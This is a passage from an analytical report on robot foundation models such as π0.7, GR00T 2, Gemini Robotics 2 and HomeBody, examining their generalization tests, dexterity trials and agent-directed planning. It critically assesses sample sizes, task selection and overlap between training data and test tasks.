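In two further tests, the robot had to do the reverse of what its training data showed. If every recording of a dirty table shows people putting plates in the dish bin, a policy can predict the movement from the image alone and learn to ignore the instruction. In "reverse bussing", the robot had to put seven dishes and utensils in the trash and five pieces of rubbish in the dish bin. In the other, it had to move a plate of frozen food from the microwave to the fridge, although the company had collected data only on moving food from the fridge to the microwave.

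π0.7 improved significantly on the earlier models in both tests. For the microwave task, the subgoal images were critical. The robot already knew how to open both doors and carry a plate, so the skills were familiar, and what it had to do was use them in an order that contradicted its recordings. That makes the reversed tests good evidence that the instruction controls the robot's behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the robot can do physically unfamiliar work.

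### Shirt folding with an unfamiliar robot

Ai and colleagues tested transfer between robot bodies in stages. The easiest task was setting a table, because several kinds of robot had supplied data for it. All the models managed it on a stationary two-armed robot that had supplied none. Moving skills from the large UR5e arms to a smaller two-armed robot was harder. π0.5 did very poorly at putting a pouch in a backpack and nesting plastic containers, while π0.6 and π0.7 did well at both. The researchers then moved the task of putting shirts in a grocery bag from the smaller two-armed robot to a single UR5e arm, and π0.7 clearly beat both predecessors.

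The robots sometimes had to change their method. On the small robot, operators held the bag open with one arm and inserted the shirt with the other. With a single UR5e arm, π0.7 reached over the bag and dropped the shirt in from above. When folding clothes on the small robot, operators often tilted the gripper to press the fabric against the table. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 gripped the cloth vertically, which suits those arms better, so it was not merely replaying the recorded movements.

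The main test was folding a T-shirt. Physical Intelligence had no recordings of the UR5e arms folding laundry, and the arms are heavy, hard to teleoperate and poorly suited to precise grasps. Each trial began with the shirt flat on the table. The robot earned one point for each of three folds, even if the edges were up to five inches out of line, and up to three more for the shirt's final appearance. A trial counted as a success only if the robot earned all six points.

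For comparison, the company recruited ten of its most experienced teleoperators. They had an average of 375 hours of practice across its robots and extensive experience with the small robot, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without a warm-up. The results were close:

| | Success rate | Task progress |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 80% | 85.6% |
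| Expert teleoperators, first attempts with these arms | 80.6% | 90.9% |

The human success rate doesn't quite match a whole number of successes in 30 attempts, since 24 would be 80% and 25 would be 83.3%. Either way, 30 attempts are too few to rule out a considerable difference between people and the policy. For 24 successes, the 95% interval is about 63% to 90%.

Task progress scores count partial completion, which success rates leave out. Because a success earns a full score, the reported averages imply that people earned about half the points in their failed attempts, while π0.7 earned only about 28%. The operators seem to have been better at saving part of the job when a fold went wrong.

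The operators also had to use a remote control they found awkward, and would presumably improve with practice, so the comparison doesn't show that π0.7 folds shirts as well as a person does by hand. It does suggest that a company could record a skill on cheap, light arms and use it on industrial ones, where demonstrations cost more to collect, though the first version would fail about one time in five.

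### Loading an air fryer

Physical Intelligence also gave π0.7 jobs for which the company had deliberately collected no robot data. From an instruction alone, π0.7 could do short jobs such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker, spinning a desk fan or wiping a pair of headphones. Longer jobs were harder, and included loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, emptying fake fries from the basket onto a plate, and toasting half a bagel. The bagel task had seven scored steps, including turning the knob and fetching a plate from an overhead cupboard.

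When the prompt simply asked the robot to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and did only part of the job. It did much better when a person gave it one step at a time, such as "open the air fryer" and then "pick up the sweet potato", a method Ai and colleagues call coaching. In their scored trials, subgoal images improved coached performance further, while the earlier models did very poorly because they couldn't follow the commands well enough.

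The scoring covered four steps: opening the air fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the air fryer. It didn't cover choosing a temperature or checking whether the potato was cooked.

The attempt without coaching failed, but the same policy could produce many of the movements when a coach told it which one to make. This suggests that planning was a large part of the difficulty.

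The company then fine-tuned the planner on the coaching sessions so that it could produce the next instruction itself. In five tasks, the robot working alone roughly matched its coached performance. The tasks were no longer new to the planner by then, but nobody had needed to teleoperate the arms through them. Talking a robot through loading an air fryer takes much less equipment and skill than recording demonstrations, and a customer could conceivably do it at home.

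### Recombined skills or overlapping data

Physical Intelligence presents the air fryer test as evidence of compositional generalization, or the recombining of familiar skills. After a long search of its training data for the closest examples, the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in a home and some material in DROID, a public collection of robot data. It describes these as quite different from what the robot did in the test.

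The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this. In the DROID footage that the company published, a Franka robot arm opens the drawer of an air fryer and puts a bottle inside. Putting a sweet potato inside has nearly the same structure. The Decoder compares this to a long-running debate over whether a language model's good answer may come from a very similar question in its training text.

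The overlap seriously weakens the claim that the task was new. The training data contained the central sequence of opening the drawer and putting something in it, but performed by a Franka arm. That arm has a different shape and different joints from the robot in the test, so copying its commands would not have loaded the potato. On this evidence, the task was partly familiar, but the kitchen, the object and the robot body performing it were new.

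The overlap also makes the uncoached attempt look worse. If the data included a close example, it was not enough for the robot to finish the job from a single instruction. Physical Intelligence can reasonably argue that spoken directions would not have helped so much if the policy only retrieved recordings. A sceptic can reply that the directions broke the job into steps the policy already knew.

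Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of its robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first version did substantially worse on short tasks for which the company had collected no data. This could be because a robot exposed to many skills can combine them more freely, but a simpler explanation is that the varied recordings contained more near matches to the test tasks.

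A more direct test would be to remove every recording of an air fryer, retrain the model and measure how much its performance fell. Developers could repeat this for many tasks and report how performance varied with the similarity between each task and the closest example left in the training data. If the robot did well even when nothing similar was left, overlap with the training data would be a poor explanation for its success. Retraining a large model for each comparison would be expensive, which may be why developers instead search the data for similar examples afterwards.

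π0.7 learned partly from recordings of earlier robots being tested. As a precaution, the researchers excluded recordings from tests of generalization, so the policy didn't train on earlier robots' attempts at the same tests. Ai and colleagues report that robots often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, but 60% to 80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar pairings of task and robot. At 70%, a robot would fail at least three times as often as on those familiar tasks.

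### Fifty selected tasks and sixty varied ones

The π0.7 trials covered a few new tasks in detail. NVIDIA and LiberAI, which developed the robot model Liber-0, each tested a longer list of tasks in 2026. With a longer list, one lucky choice of task is less likely to determine the result, provided the developer doesn't select tasks based on their results.

NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks and reported success rates of 40% with no training demonstrations of the task, 71% with one and 95% with five. Only the 40% is a zero-shot result. The other two figures show that the model learned these tasks from very few demonstrations.

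However, NVIDIA selected the 50 tasks because GR00T 2 did well on them after adaptation. The effect on the averages follows from simple arithmetic. If s is the share of candidate tasks that the company kept, then

success on all candidates = s × (success on kept tasks) + (1 − s) × (success on dropped tasks)

Suppose, for illustration, that the company had tried 100 tasks and dropped half. If the dropped tasks had success rates of 10%, 20% and 40% with zero, one and five demonstrations, the averages over all 100 would be 25%, about 46% and about 68%. The reported figures would still be correct for the 50 remaining tasks, but they would be a poor guide to the success rate on a task that a customer picked.

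Selection affects the 95% figure most, because the company chose which tasks to keep by how well the robot did after adaptation. Chance may raise the figure further if the company used the same trials to choose the tasks and to calculate the figure. For example, suppose a robot has a true success rate of 80% on every task and is tested ten times on each. If its developer kept only the tasks with nine or ten successes, the average on those tasks would be about 93%, even though the robot was no better at them than at the others.

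The 71% after one demonstration and the 40% before training come from separate trials, so luck in the trials after five demonstrations can't raise them in the same way. Both figures are still probably higher than they would be for an unselected list of tasks. A robot that learns a task from five demonstrations can usually partly learn it from one, and tasks that need little adaptation tend to resemble what the model can already do. The link is looser for the 40%, because a robot can fail completely at a task before training and still learn it quickly.

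Even allowing for selection, GR00T 2 could learn dozens of tasks from five demonstrations each, which might take an operator minutes to record. Physical Intelligence had collected hours of data for most of its Robot Olympics tasks. Many of those tasks were probably harder, so the difference can't all be progress, but even for easy jobs, a robot that needs five examples is far more practical than one that needs five hundred.

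LiberAI tested Liber-0 on 60 tasks without training it on them and reported success in 36% of 600 trials. The robot succeeded in 63.5% of trials on pick-and-place tasks, which involved lifting an object and setting it down somewhere else, but in 10.5% of trials on the hardest group of tasks. A developer that tested only pick-and-place tasks could have reported a success rate nearly twice as high for the same model.

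If all 600 trials were independent, the 95% interval around 36% would be about 32% to 40%. But there were only ten trials per task on average, and the groups differed widely, so the choice of the 60 tasks matters more than the number of trials.

Liber-0's 36% and GR00T 2's 40% can't be compared reliably because of how NVIDIA's tasks were selected. Ai and colleagues report 60% to 80% for π0.7, which isn't comparable with either figure. They tested few unfamiliar tasks, the range also covers familiar tasks on an unfamiliar robot, and a person gave directions during some of the longer jobs. Comparisons within each company are more informative. π0.7 does worse on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones, and Liber-0 does far worse on its hardest group of tasks than on picking things up.

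### Results by kind of novelty

The jobs and scoring rules differ from row to row, so the percentages do not rank the models.

| What was new | Model and test | What training had covered | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | π0.5: cleaning jobs in new homes | The chores, in other homes | A model trained on data from the test homes | Nearly equal with about 100 training environments; 83% of subtasks completed in the cleaning tests |
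| Object | π0.5: moving named objects into a drawer | Similar movements with other objects | The same model without web data | 94% against 74%, averaged over subtasks |
| Place and object | Helix 2.5: 3 chores, 420 trials in 30 homes | All three chores, in other places | The same model without Index pretraining | 56% against 9%, whole jobs only |
| Place and instruction | π0.7: 14 scenarios in 6 rooms | Related skills in other rooms | π0.5 and π0.6 | π0.7 followed a much larger share of instructions |
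| Instruction | π0.7: 2 reversed tasks | The same tasks in the usual direction | π0.5 and π0.6 | π0.7 did significantly better; subgoal images were critical for one task |
| Embodiment | π0.7: folding a shirt with UR5e arms | Folding by other robots, and other jobs with these arms | 10 expert teleoperators, 30 attempts | 80% against 80.6% |
| Task, with partial overlap | π0.7: loading an air fryer | Two recordings of closing one, and a different robot putting a bottle in one | The same robot with spoken coaching | Part of the job without coaching; much better with it |
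| Task | GR00T 2: 50 tasks selected for good results after adaptation | No demonstrations of the task in the zero-shot test | One and five demonstrations | 40% with none, 71% with one, 95% with five |
| Task | Liber-0: 60 tasks, 600 trials | No training on the individual tasks | Groups of easier and harder tasks | 36% overall; 63.5% on pick-and-place and 10.5% on the hardest group |

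## Developers' trials of dexterity and whole-body movement

Developers also test robots on jobs, new or familiar, that require difficult movements. Some involve using several fingers together or fitting a plug into a socket with little clearance. Others require a humanoid to keep its balance while it reaches for something. As in the trials in unfamiliar homes, most of the figures come from the companies that built the robots.

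Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, published unusually detailed results in July 2026 for Gemini Robotics 2, a VLA that can control a whole humanoid. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, explains that earlier models in the series moved only the upper body, for work at a table. A separate embodied-reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the longer jobs. The company tested a single trained version of the VLA on three combinations of robot and hand, with the results that Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports:

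| Robot and hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 humanoid, Inspire hands | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up an object from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 humanoid, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
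| Franka Duo arms, two-jaw Robotiq gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Sort varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The five tasks with the SharpaWave hand average 49%, but that figure describes none of them well. All five rates are multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 trials per task. If there were 25, the 95% interval is about 75% to 98% for unscrewing a bulb and about 20% to 56% for screwing one in, so the difference between those two tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance. The order of the other three is much less certain, because chance could easily explain a difference between 32% and 44% at that sample size.

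When a robot unscrews a bulb, the thread guides the bulb out. To screw one in, the robot has to line the bulb up with the socket, press gently, find the start of the thread, and keep the bulb straight while it lets go and regrips for each turn. A small tilt at the start can jam the thread several turns later. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) gives much the same explanation, that unscrewing is forgiving while screwing in requires holding an alignment and applying torque at once. This is a reasonable guess, but confirming it would require a breakdown of how the failed trials went wrong.

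### Reaching, crouching and standing on one foot

Apollo 2 picked objects off a shelf in about three trials out of four but off the floor in fewer than half. Crouching to reach the floor shifts the robot's centre of mass and moves its head cameras, and small errors in the legs also displace the hand. A one-degree error at the ankles moves a shoulder 1.2 metres above them by about two centimetres, enough to spoil a grasp on a small object.

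Figure's living-room test had a better result than the floor test, but Figure had fine-tuned its model on collecting toys and allowed up to a minute for each, enough time to try again. A robot that succeeds at 45.7% of grasps would pick up an object within five tries about 95% of the time, if the tries were independent and a failed one did no harm.

NVIDIA ran whole-body trials with GR00T 2 Turbo, a smaller version of its world-action model that runs on a computer inside the robot. The humanoid served popcorn in all 48 trials and cleared a table in 93% of attempts, according to Infobae, but it succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts to wipe up a liquid with a towel under its foot.

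When the robot serves popcorn, both feet can support it. In the towel task, the robot has to press down with one foot and slide that foot across a floor that is slippery where the liquid is, while the other leg carries most of the weight. GR00T 2 Turbo takes 124 milliseconds for each prediction, or about eight a second, so a slip can begin between two predictions and the faster controller has to deal with it. The robot succeeded in all 48 popcorn trials, but the 95% interval for its success rate extends down to about 93%.

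Parada concedes that Google DeepMind's robots also need to move faster. Parada's example of their current level is a humanoid that walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf.

### Why a simple gripper often does better

A two-jaw gripper has one degree of freedom, or independent way of moving, which sets the distance between its jaws. The SharpaWave hand has 22. In an action chunk of 50 steps, the policy has to output 100 numbers for a pair of grippers and 2,200 for a pair of these hands. Many of the numbers for the hands depend on one another, because if one finger pushes harder, another has to push back or the object rolls.

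Flat jaws also correct some errors. When they close on a slightly crooked plug, they turn it until its sides lie flat against them, which makes its position in the grip fairly predictable for the policy. Fingertips can hold the same plug in many positions, and they block the cameras' view of part of it. Operators also find a many-fingered hand harder to teleoperate, so good training demonstrations take more work to collect.

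Google DeepMind's figures don't show how large the gripper's advantage is, because the hands and the gripper did different tasks on different robots. Tying a bag would be harder than general pick and place, whichever hand the robot used. Utomo concludes from the table that extra degrees of freedom made the robots worse at fine work, but the data aren't enough to support that.

*Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* reports a somewhat closer comparison by NVIDIA. On short object-moving tasks, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time with YAM arms and 30% with Dexter, a robot with two many-fingered hands. When another model marked on the camera image where to grasp the object and where to put it, the rates rose to 92% and 70%. Choosing the wrong place to grasp or put the object therefore explained many of the failures on both robots, but Dexter still did worse after the marks had largely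 removed that problem. The robots' arms also differed, so the hands may not account for the whole gap.

The argument for giving robots hands is that grippers do some jobs badly or can't do them at all. Physical Intelligence's gripper, for instance, was too wide to fit into a shirt sleeve, and much household equipment is designed for fingers and a thumb. For factory work that only involves putting parts into slots, grippers have had better results so far.

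A new robot body also lowers reliability at first. Google DeepMind offers a smaller VLA, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, that Parada says can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. In tests by Google DeepMind (2026), its success rate rose with training time from 6.7% to 53.3% on a robot called SO101, and from 24.4% to 75.6% on one made by Dexmate. The previous version reached only 6.7% and 33.3%, but the new one still failed nearly half the time on the SO101 and about a quarter of the time on the Dexmate robot.

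### What Gemini Robotics 2.5 changed

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, which it had tested on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, handling a pipette and tying a bow. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, citing Ars Technica, reports that in laboratory tests the success rate was 30% to 100% higher than the previous version's and speed rose by 20% to 30%. The improvement varied by type of task, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026).

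These are relative gains, and their meaning depends on the starting point:

new success rate = (1 + relative gain) × old success rate

A 100% gain could raise a robot's success rate from 10% to 20%, still too low for most purposes, or from 45% to 90%. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the previous model's rate must have been 50% or lower where it doubled, and about 77% or lower where it rose by 30%. So even on the types of task that improved least, the previous model must have failed at least 23% of the time on average.

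Neither news report gives absolute success rates for the 200 tasks. If the success rate for screwing in a bulb improved by an amount within the reported range, it would now be between 47% and 72%, but nobody has published the actual rate. The only absolute success rate in the reports is 96%, for Apollo 2 robots sorting car parts at Mercedes-Benz factories. Infobae's opening sentence applies that figure to all the tasks, but the article's later account of the factory trial makes clear that it covers only the sorting.

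The speed gain is small compared with the gap between robots and people. A job that took the previous model a minute would now take 42 to 50 seconds. A robot that used to take three times as long as a person would still take more than twice as long.

Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Robotics 2.5* credits the model with "human-level dexterity" but gives no measurements. In July, Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at the company, had called true dexterity a distant goal, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Doubling a 40% success rate in under four months would be fast progress, but the robot would still fail one time in five, probably far more often than an adult sealing freezer bags. Supporting the claim would require a timed comparison with people on the same tasks.

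Part of the gain may come from simulation. Google DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's most recent models, to turn footage from real cameras into thousands of simulated trials, which supplemented real demonstrations. Infobae reports that the same model helped researchers work out from video why a task had failed. Carolina Parada, who leads the company's robotics work, told Ars Technica that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many tasks.

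### Learning from practice

A developer that wants high accuracy on one job can let the robot practise it through reinforcement learning. Unlike imitation training, this method can reward the robot for inserting a plug and penalise it for jamming one. Practice on a real robot also exposes the policy to its own mistakes, such as holding the plug slightly too low, which a skilled operator's demonstrations may never contain.

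Physical Intelligence applied this to its π*0.6 model in November 2025, with laundry folding, box assembly and espresso making as the main tasks. The company's RECAP method relies on a value model, which learned from the outcomes of the robot's attempts to estimate how many steps remained before success, with a heavy penalty for situations that led to failure. RECAP then scored each movement by comparing two estimates:

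advantage = (steps expected at the start) − (steps taken) − (steps expected afterwards)

Suppose that when the robot reaches for the coffee holder, the value model predicts that the task will take 400 more steps. Fifty steps later, it predicts 300 more. The advantage is 400 − 50 − 300 = 50, so the movement went better than predicted. If the robot instead knocks the holder sideways and the second prediction is 420 steps, the advantage is −70. RECAP turns these scores into labels, good or poor, and uses them much as π0.7 uses its quality labels, but RECAP's labels are based on results and apply to single movements within an attempt.

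The company says RECAP more than doubled throughput on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. Even a rise in success rate from 80% to 90% would halve how often someone has to come over and help. In one run, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

NVIDIA reports that GR00T 2's success rate on insertion tasks rose from 88% to 96% after reinforcement learning, so failures fell by two thirds. At those rates, the chance of completing a job with five insertions and no retries would rise from about 53% to 82%. In other tests, GR00T 2 worked with a reasoning model that tracked its progress, and plugged five network cables into a switch in 19 of 20 runs and five chargers into sockets in all 20. The 95% confidence interval for 19 out of 20 is about 76% to 99%, so the cable result alone can't show whether the combined system does better than 82%.

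Insertion suits this kind of practice unusually well. An attempt takes seconds, a failed one rarely breaks anything, and a computer can often check the result because a connected cable produces a signal. With shirt folding, by contrast, a person has to judge whether the shirt is neatly folded and crumple it again for the next attempt. Practice that raises accuracy on one plug may also not help much with another. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a method that reduces the amount of practice needed. It uses a compact signal from a pretrained VLA to improve throughput on precise tasks with a few hours of data.

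People need far less. Rao told reporters that a person adjusts after one or two mistakes, while robots still learn much less efficiently.

### Toyota's comparison of pretrained and single-task policies

Practice usually begins with a policy that has already learned many other tasks. Most developers' trials are small and often lack a fair comparison, so it is hard to tell from them whether this earlier training helps with dexterous work. Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports a much more careful test, with 1,800 trials on real two-armed robots and more than 47,000 in simulation.

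The researchers pretrained policies on about 1,700 hours of robot data covering many tasks. They tested these policies before and after fine-tuning on each task, and compared them with policies of the same general design trained from scratch on a single task. The harder tasks included coring and slicing an apple and fitting a brake disc to a bicycle wheel. The people running the real-world trials didn't know which policy was controlling the robot, and the order was random. Each policy typically had 50 real-world trials or 200 simulated ones per task. At a 50% success rate, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way with 50 trials and about 7 with 200.

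After fine-tuning, the pretrained policies generally outperformed the single-task ones, most clearly when conditions differed from those in the training demonstrations. They could also learn a new task with one-third to one-fifth as much data. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policies did not consistently outperform the single-task ones. A company could therefore expect pretraining to lower the cost of teaching a robot each new job, but it would still need to train the robot for that job.

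Toyota's result is less dramatic than Figure's 56% against 9%, but more informative about dexterity. Figure tested its weaker model, which had no pretraining, in unfamiliar homes, while Toyota tested its single-task policies more fairly, on the job they had trained for. Toyota's researchers also found that how they rescaled the data before training could affect performance more than changes to the model's design. They warn that many robotics papers report too few trials to distinguish a real improvement from noise. Toyota was testing its own models, but it ran the trials blind, which removes one of the easiest ways for a developer to favour them.

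### Can robots learn dexterity without touch?

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that training on large collections of video of people at work, a popular plan among humanoid companies, won't produce dexterous hands. Video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or whether the object is starting to slip. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light contact, with around 1,000 in each fingertip.

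Brooks cites experiments by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a person took a match from a box and lit it. With numbed fingertips, the person fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, despite still being able to see everything. Brooks also argues that speech and image recognition succeeded partly because engineers had spent decades working out how to capture and prepare sound and pictures. No comparable tradition exists for touch, he says, so developers can't simply collect the missing data and train a larger model.

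GR00T 2 is a good test of this argument because it learned largely from video of people and, according to The Decoder's account relayed by Infobae, doesn't yet process direct touch data. Robots using it have lit matches and plugged in cables and chargers. In one experiment, NVIDIA trained the model on laboratory procedures filmed by cameras on a person's head and wrists, then tested it on Dexter's robotic hands. The robot succeeded at all four procedures without any teleoperated demonstrations of them. On a wider set of 72 tasks, Dexter's success rate rose from 50% to 70% as NVIDIA increased the share of its human video used in training from none to all.

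So touch sensors aren't necessary for every task that people do partly by feel. The robot turning a key in the Robot Olympics was earlier evidence of this. Robots without them still get some indirect information about force. When a plug jams, the joints stop short of their targets, and a wrist camera may show the cable bending.

Brooks's match experiment doesn't rule this out, however, since the person with numb fingers did eventually light the match. Numbness reduced the person's speed and sureness, which are where robots remain weakest. GR00T 2 sometimes misses a screw that is only half turned. A half-turned screw looks much like a tight one, but a person feels the resistance rise as the head meets the surface. Starting a bulb on its thread and closing a plastic seal also depend on small changes in force, and Gemini Robotics 2 failed at both in most trials.

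A lack of touch sensing may not explain those failures, because the hands also had many joints to coordinate. The hardware may not have been the obstacle either. IT-Online's *Nvidia Isaac GR00T is a reference for academic research* (2026) describes the Sharpa Wave as a tactile hand, but Parada describes Gemini Robotics 2 as turning vision and language into movement, and mentions no touch input. Infobae reports that version 2.5 also drew on a Chinese collection of 5,000 hours of manipulation with touch data, shared across several robots. Google DeepMind's product page and the UA.News report don't mention this, so it needs confirmation.

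Experiments with simpler hands show that touch can help, but that some skills don't need it. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI trained a five-fingered hand in simulation to turn a block on its palm, and the real hand did so without using touch sensors. In *Rotating without Seeing* (2023), Yin and colleagues covered one side of a robot hand with cheap sensors that register only contact or no contact, and the hand rotated unfamiliar objects without a camera. Both groups used reinforcement learning in simulation, where a hand can practise for the equivalent of years, and neither relied on video of people. Turning an object in the palm is a much narrower skill than tying a bag.

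Figure's Helix 02 uses readings from its fingertip sensors, and the company has filmed it handling a syringe. Figure hasn't published results for the same robot with the sensors switched off, so outsiders can't tell how much the sensors contribute. Developers could use this kind of comparison to test Brooks's argument about touch, with his own example of lighting a match. They would train the same hand on the same demonstrations with and without the touch signal, then compare how long it took to light the match.

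## Robots directed by general-purpose language models

A robot may fail at a job that its hands can do because it picks up the wrong object, takes the steps in the wrong order, or carries on after a grasp has failed. Developers often respond by training the policy on more data. They can instead hand these decisions to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available, which already has broad knowledge of kitchens, tools and everyday requests.

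The frontier model plans the robot's actions. For each step, it calls a program that moves the robot. The model then checks new images against the intended result and either continues or tries again. The program can be a fixed skill such as opening a drawer, a learned policy, or code that the model has just written. Developers call a model used in this way an agent.

Parts of this design are older than the current models. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes a reasoning model that estimates progress, predicts the next step and calls tools. By late 2026, some researchers thought frontier models were good enough to do without a learned policy.

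### HomeBody in an unfamiliar kitchen

Huh and colleagues at Stanford and Caltech tested that idea in September 2026 with a system called HomeBody. It connects OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot about 1.3 metres tall.

The researchers first tell the robot that it is a kitchen robot and ask it to look around. Astra chooses where it should walk, while the robot records wide-angle phone video, depth-camera images, laser scans and its own joint positions. The laser scans provide a map of the room and the robot's position in it.

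Astra then uses the recordings to build a digital twin, a three-dimensional copy of the kitchen in NVIDIA's simulator Isaac Sim. The twin and a set of saved images serve as the robot's spatial memory. The robot's cameras show only what is in front of it, so without this memory it would lose track of the cartons on the counter as soon as it turned towards the bin.

When a person makes a request, Astra chooses among five skills:

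| Skill | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Navigate | Follows a planned route to a location on the map |
| Pick | Grasps and lifts an object that Astra has selected in the camera image |
| Place | Moves the object in its hand to a chosen point in space and releases it |
| Open drawer | Lines itself up with the handle, hooks it and walks backwards |
| Pick from drawer | Reaches into the open drawer and lifts the object clear of the edge |

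Astra determines only what should happen and where. A gaming laptop computes how the arm moves, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*. The robot uses spatial memory to navigate and visual servoing to grasp, according to 雷峰网's *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」*. In visual servoing, the robot keeps correcting the position of its hand from live camera images, so it can still grasp an object when the map is off by a few centimetres.

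In one of the two published films, a person says they have forgotten their medicine and asks the robot to get it and to throw out a bad carton while it is there. The medicine is out of sight, so HomeBody uses its saved images to find the right drawer. It opens the drawer with its right hand, takes out the medicine and gives it to the person, then throws away the carton with its left hand. In the other film, it gathers bags of coffee on the kitchen island and throws away milk and juice cartons.

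HomeBody handles mistakes at two levels. If the hand closes on nothing, the robot tries another grasp or stands somewhere else. It does this without calling Astra, which is slow. If that doesn't help, the skill reports the failure and Astra changes the plan.

The kitchen was new in that none of the training data came from it, but the robot had mapped it before starting work. The request was also new, because nobody had written out the actions it would require. The robot could do only jobs that it could build from skills the researchers had prepared in advance.

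With these five skills, HomeBody can clear a counter but cannot wipe it. Engineers can add skills through the same interface but must build each one. A learned policy is less restricted. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 pressed the plunger of a French press on request, although the company had collected no robot data for that task.

Huh and colleagues show the two jobs in videos but do not report a success rate over repeated trials. All the work took place in one laboratory kitchen.

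The films also make the robot look faster than it is. 凤凰网's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) notes that they are heavily sped up, and that the robot never rummages for anything, as people often do when they tidy. Parts of the clip in which the robot takes an object out of a drawer run at 14 times real speed, so ten seconds of those parts show more than two minutes of work. Heute's *KI-Roboter räumt selbstständig die Küche auf* says the films are sped up 50 times in places, but it also attributes Astra to Google, so that figure needs confirmation.

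Some of the delay comes from Astra, which runs in a data centre. The robot stands still while it waits for Astra's next decision. The researchers also acknowledge that the finger motors overheat during long use and that building the twin takes time and money. Astra costs up to $50 per million output tokens, according to Berliner Zeitung.

### Toy assembly with and without an agent

HomeBody has no comparison that would show how much the frontier model contributes. NVIDIA ran one with GR00T 2, whose programming interface lets an agent run skills in sequence and recover from errors, as Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, describes. Here the agent directs a learned policy in place of fixed skills. In the toy-assembly trials mentioned earlier, the parts of a plane, a tractor and a Hot Wheels car lay scattered at random. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* gives the full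 results:

| Set-up | Successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| GR00T 2 with a planning agent | 98 (plane), 97 (tractor), 97 (car) |
| GR00T 2 without the agent | 71 to 84, depending on the toy |
| A previously fine-tuned policy only | 23 to 69, depending on the toy |

The Russian report doesn't explain how the second and third set-ups differed. It describes the second as the same model without the agent, so the fair measure of the agent's contribution is the rise from 71–84 to 97–98. The rise from 23 to 97 probably includes the effect of something besides the agent.

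The smaller rise is still large. At least 16 attempts in 100 failed without the agent, compared with at most three with it, so the agent must have prevented or repaired at least 81% of failures. If NVIDIA made 100 attempts per toy, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 95% interval is about 76% to 90% for 84 successes and about 92% to 99% for 97.

It could do this partly by keeping track of the job. If a wheel falls off the car while the robot is reaching for the next part, a policy that learned from successful assemblies may continue as though the wheel were in place. An agent that holds a list of the stages can compare it with the image, find the wheel missing and call that step again. As the earlier 20-step example showed, even one retry per step can turn frequent failure into frequent success, provided the system detects the failures.

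The agent also chooses which part comes next, which matters when the parts are in different places each time. Better choices can prevent failures as well as fix them, as the marks on the camera image did in NVIDIA's object-moving tests.

Toy assembly suits this method because a missing wheel is easy to see, dropping a wheel does no harm, and the robot can try again with the same part. A half-turned screw is harder because GR00T 2 sometimes overlooks it, and the agent can't order a retry for an undetected fault.

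The agent also makes the robot wait. Infobae reports that the wait averaged more than seven seconds per decision in NVIDIA's waste-sorting test. If each item took one decision, the waits alone would limit the robot to about 510 items an hour. Figure's package-sorting robot, which had no such agent, took 4.31 seconds per package. On an assembly job with ten decisions, seven-second waits would add more than a minute. That may be acceptable in a home, but on a production line the delay could cost more than the failures the agent prevents.

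### How well a model can judge progress

A robot that retries failed steps needs to check accurately whether each step worked. Google DeepMind has tested this ability separately in Gemini Robotics ER 2, its embodied-reasoning model for planning jobs that last several minutes. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) calls the model a step change in video understanding.

Google's *Video understanding*, a guide for developers, defines two tasks. In progress classification, the model watches a video and decides whether the job is 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100% complete. In moment finding, it identifies the frame where an important event happens, such as a cup becoming full or a knot being tied. Innovation Post reports that ER 2 scored 57.4% on progress classification and 91.3% on moment finding, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds.

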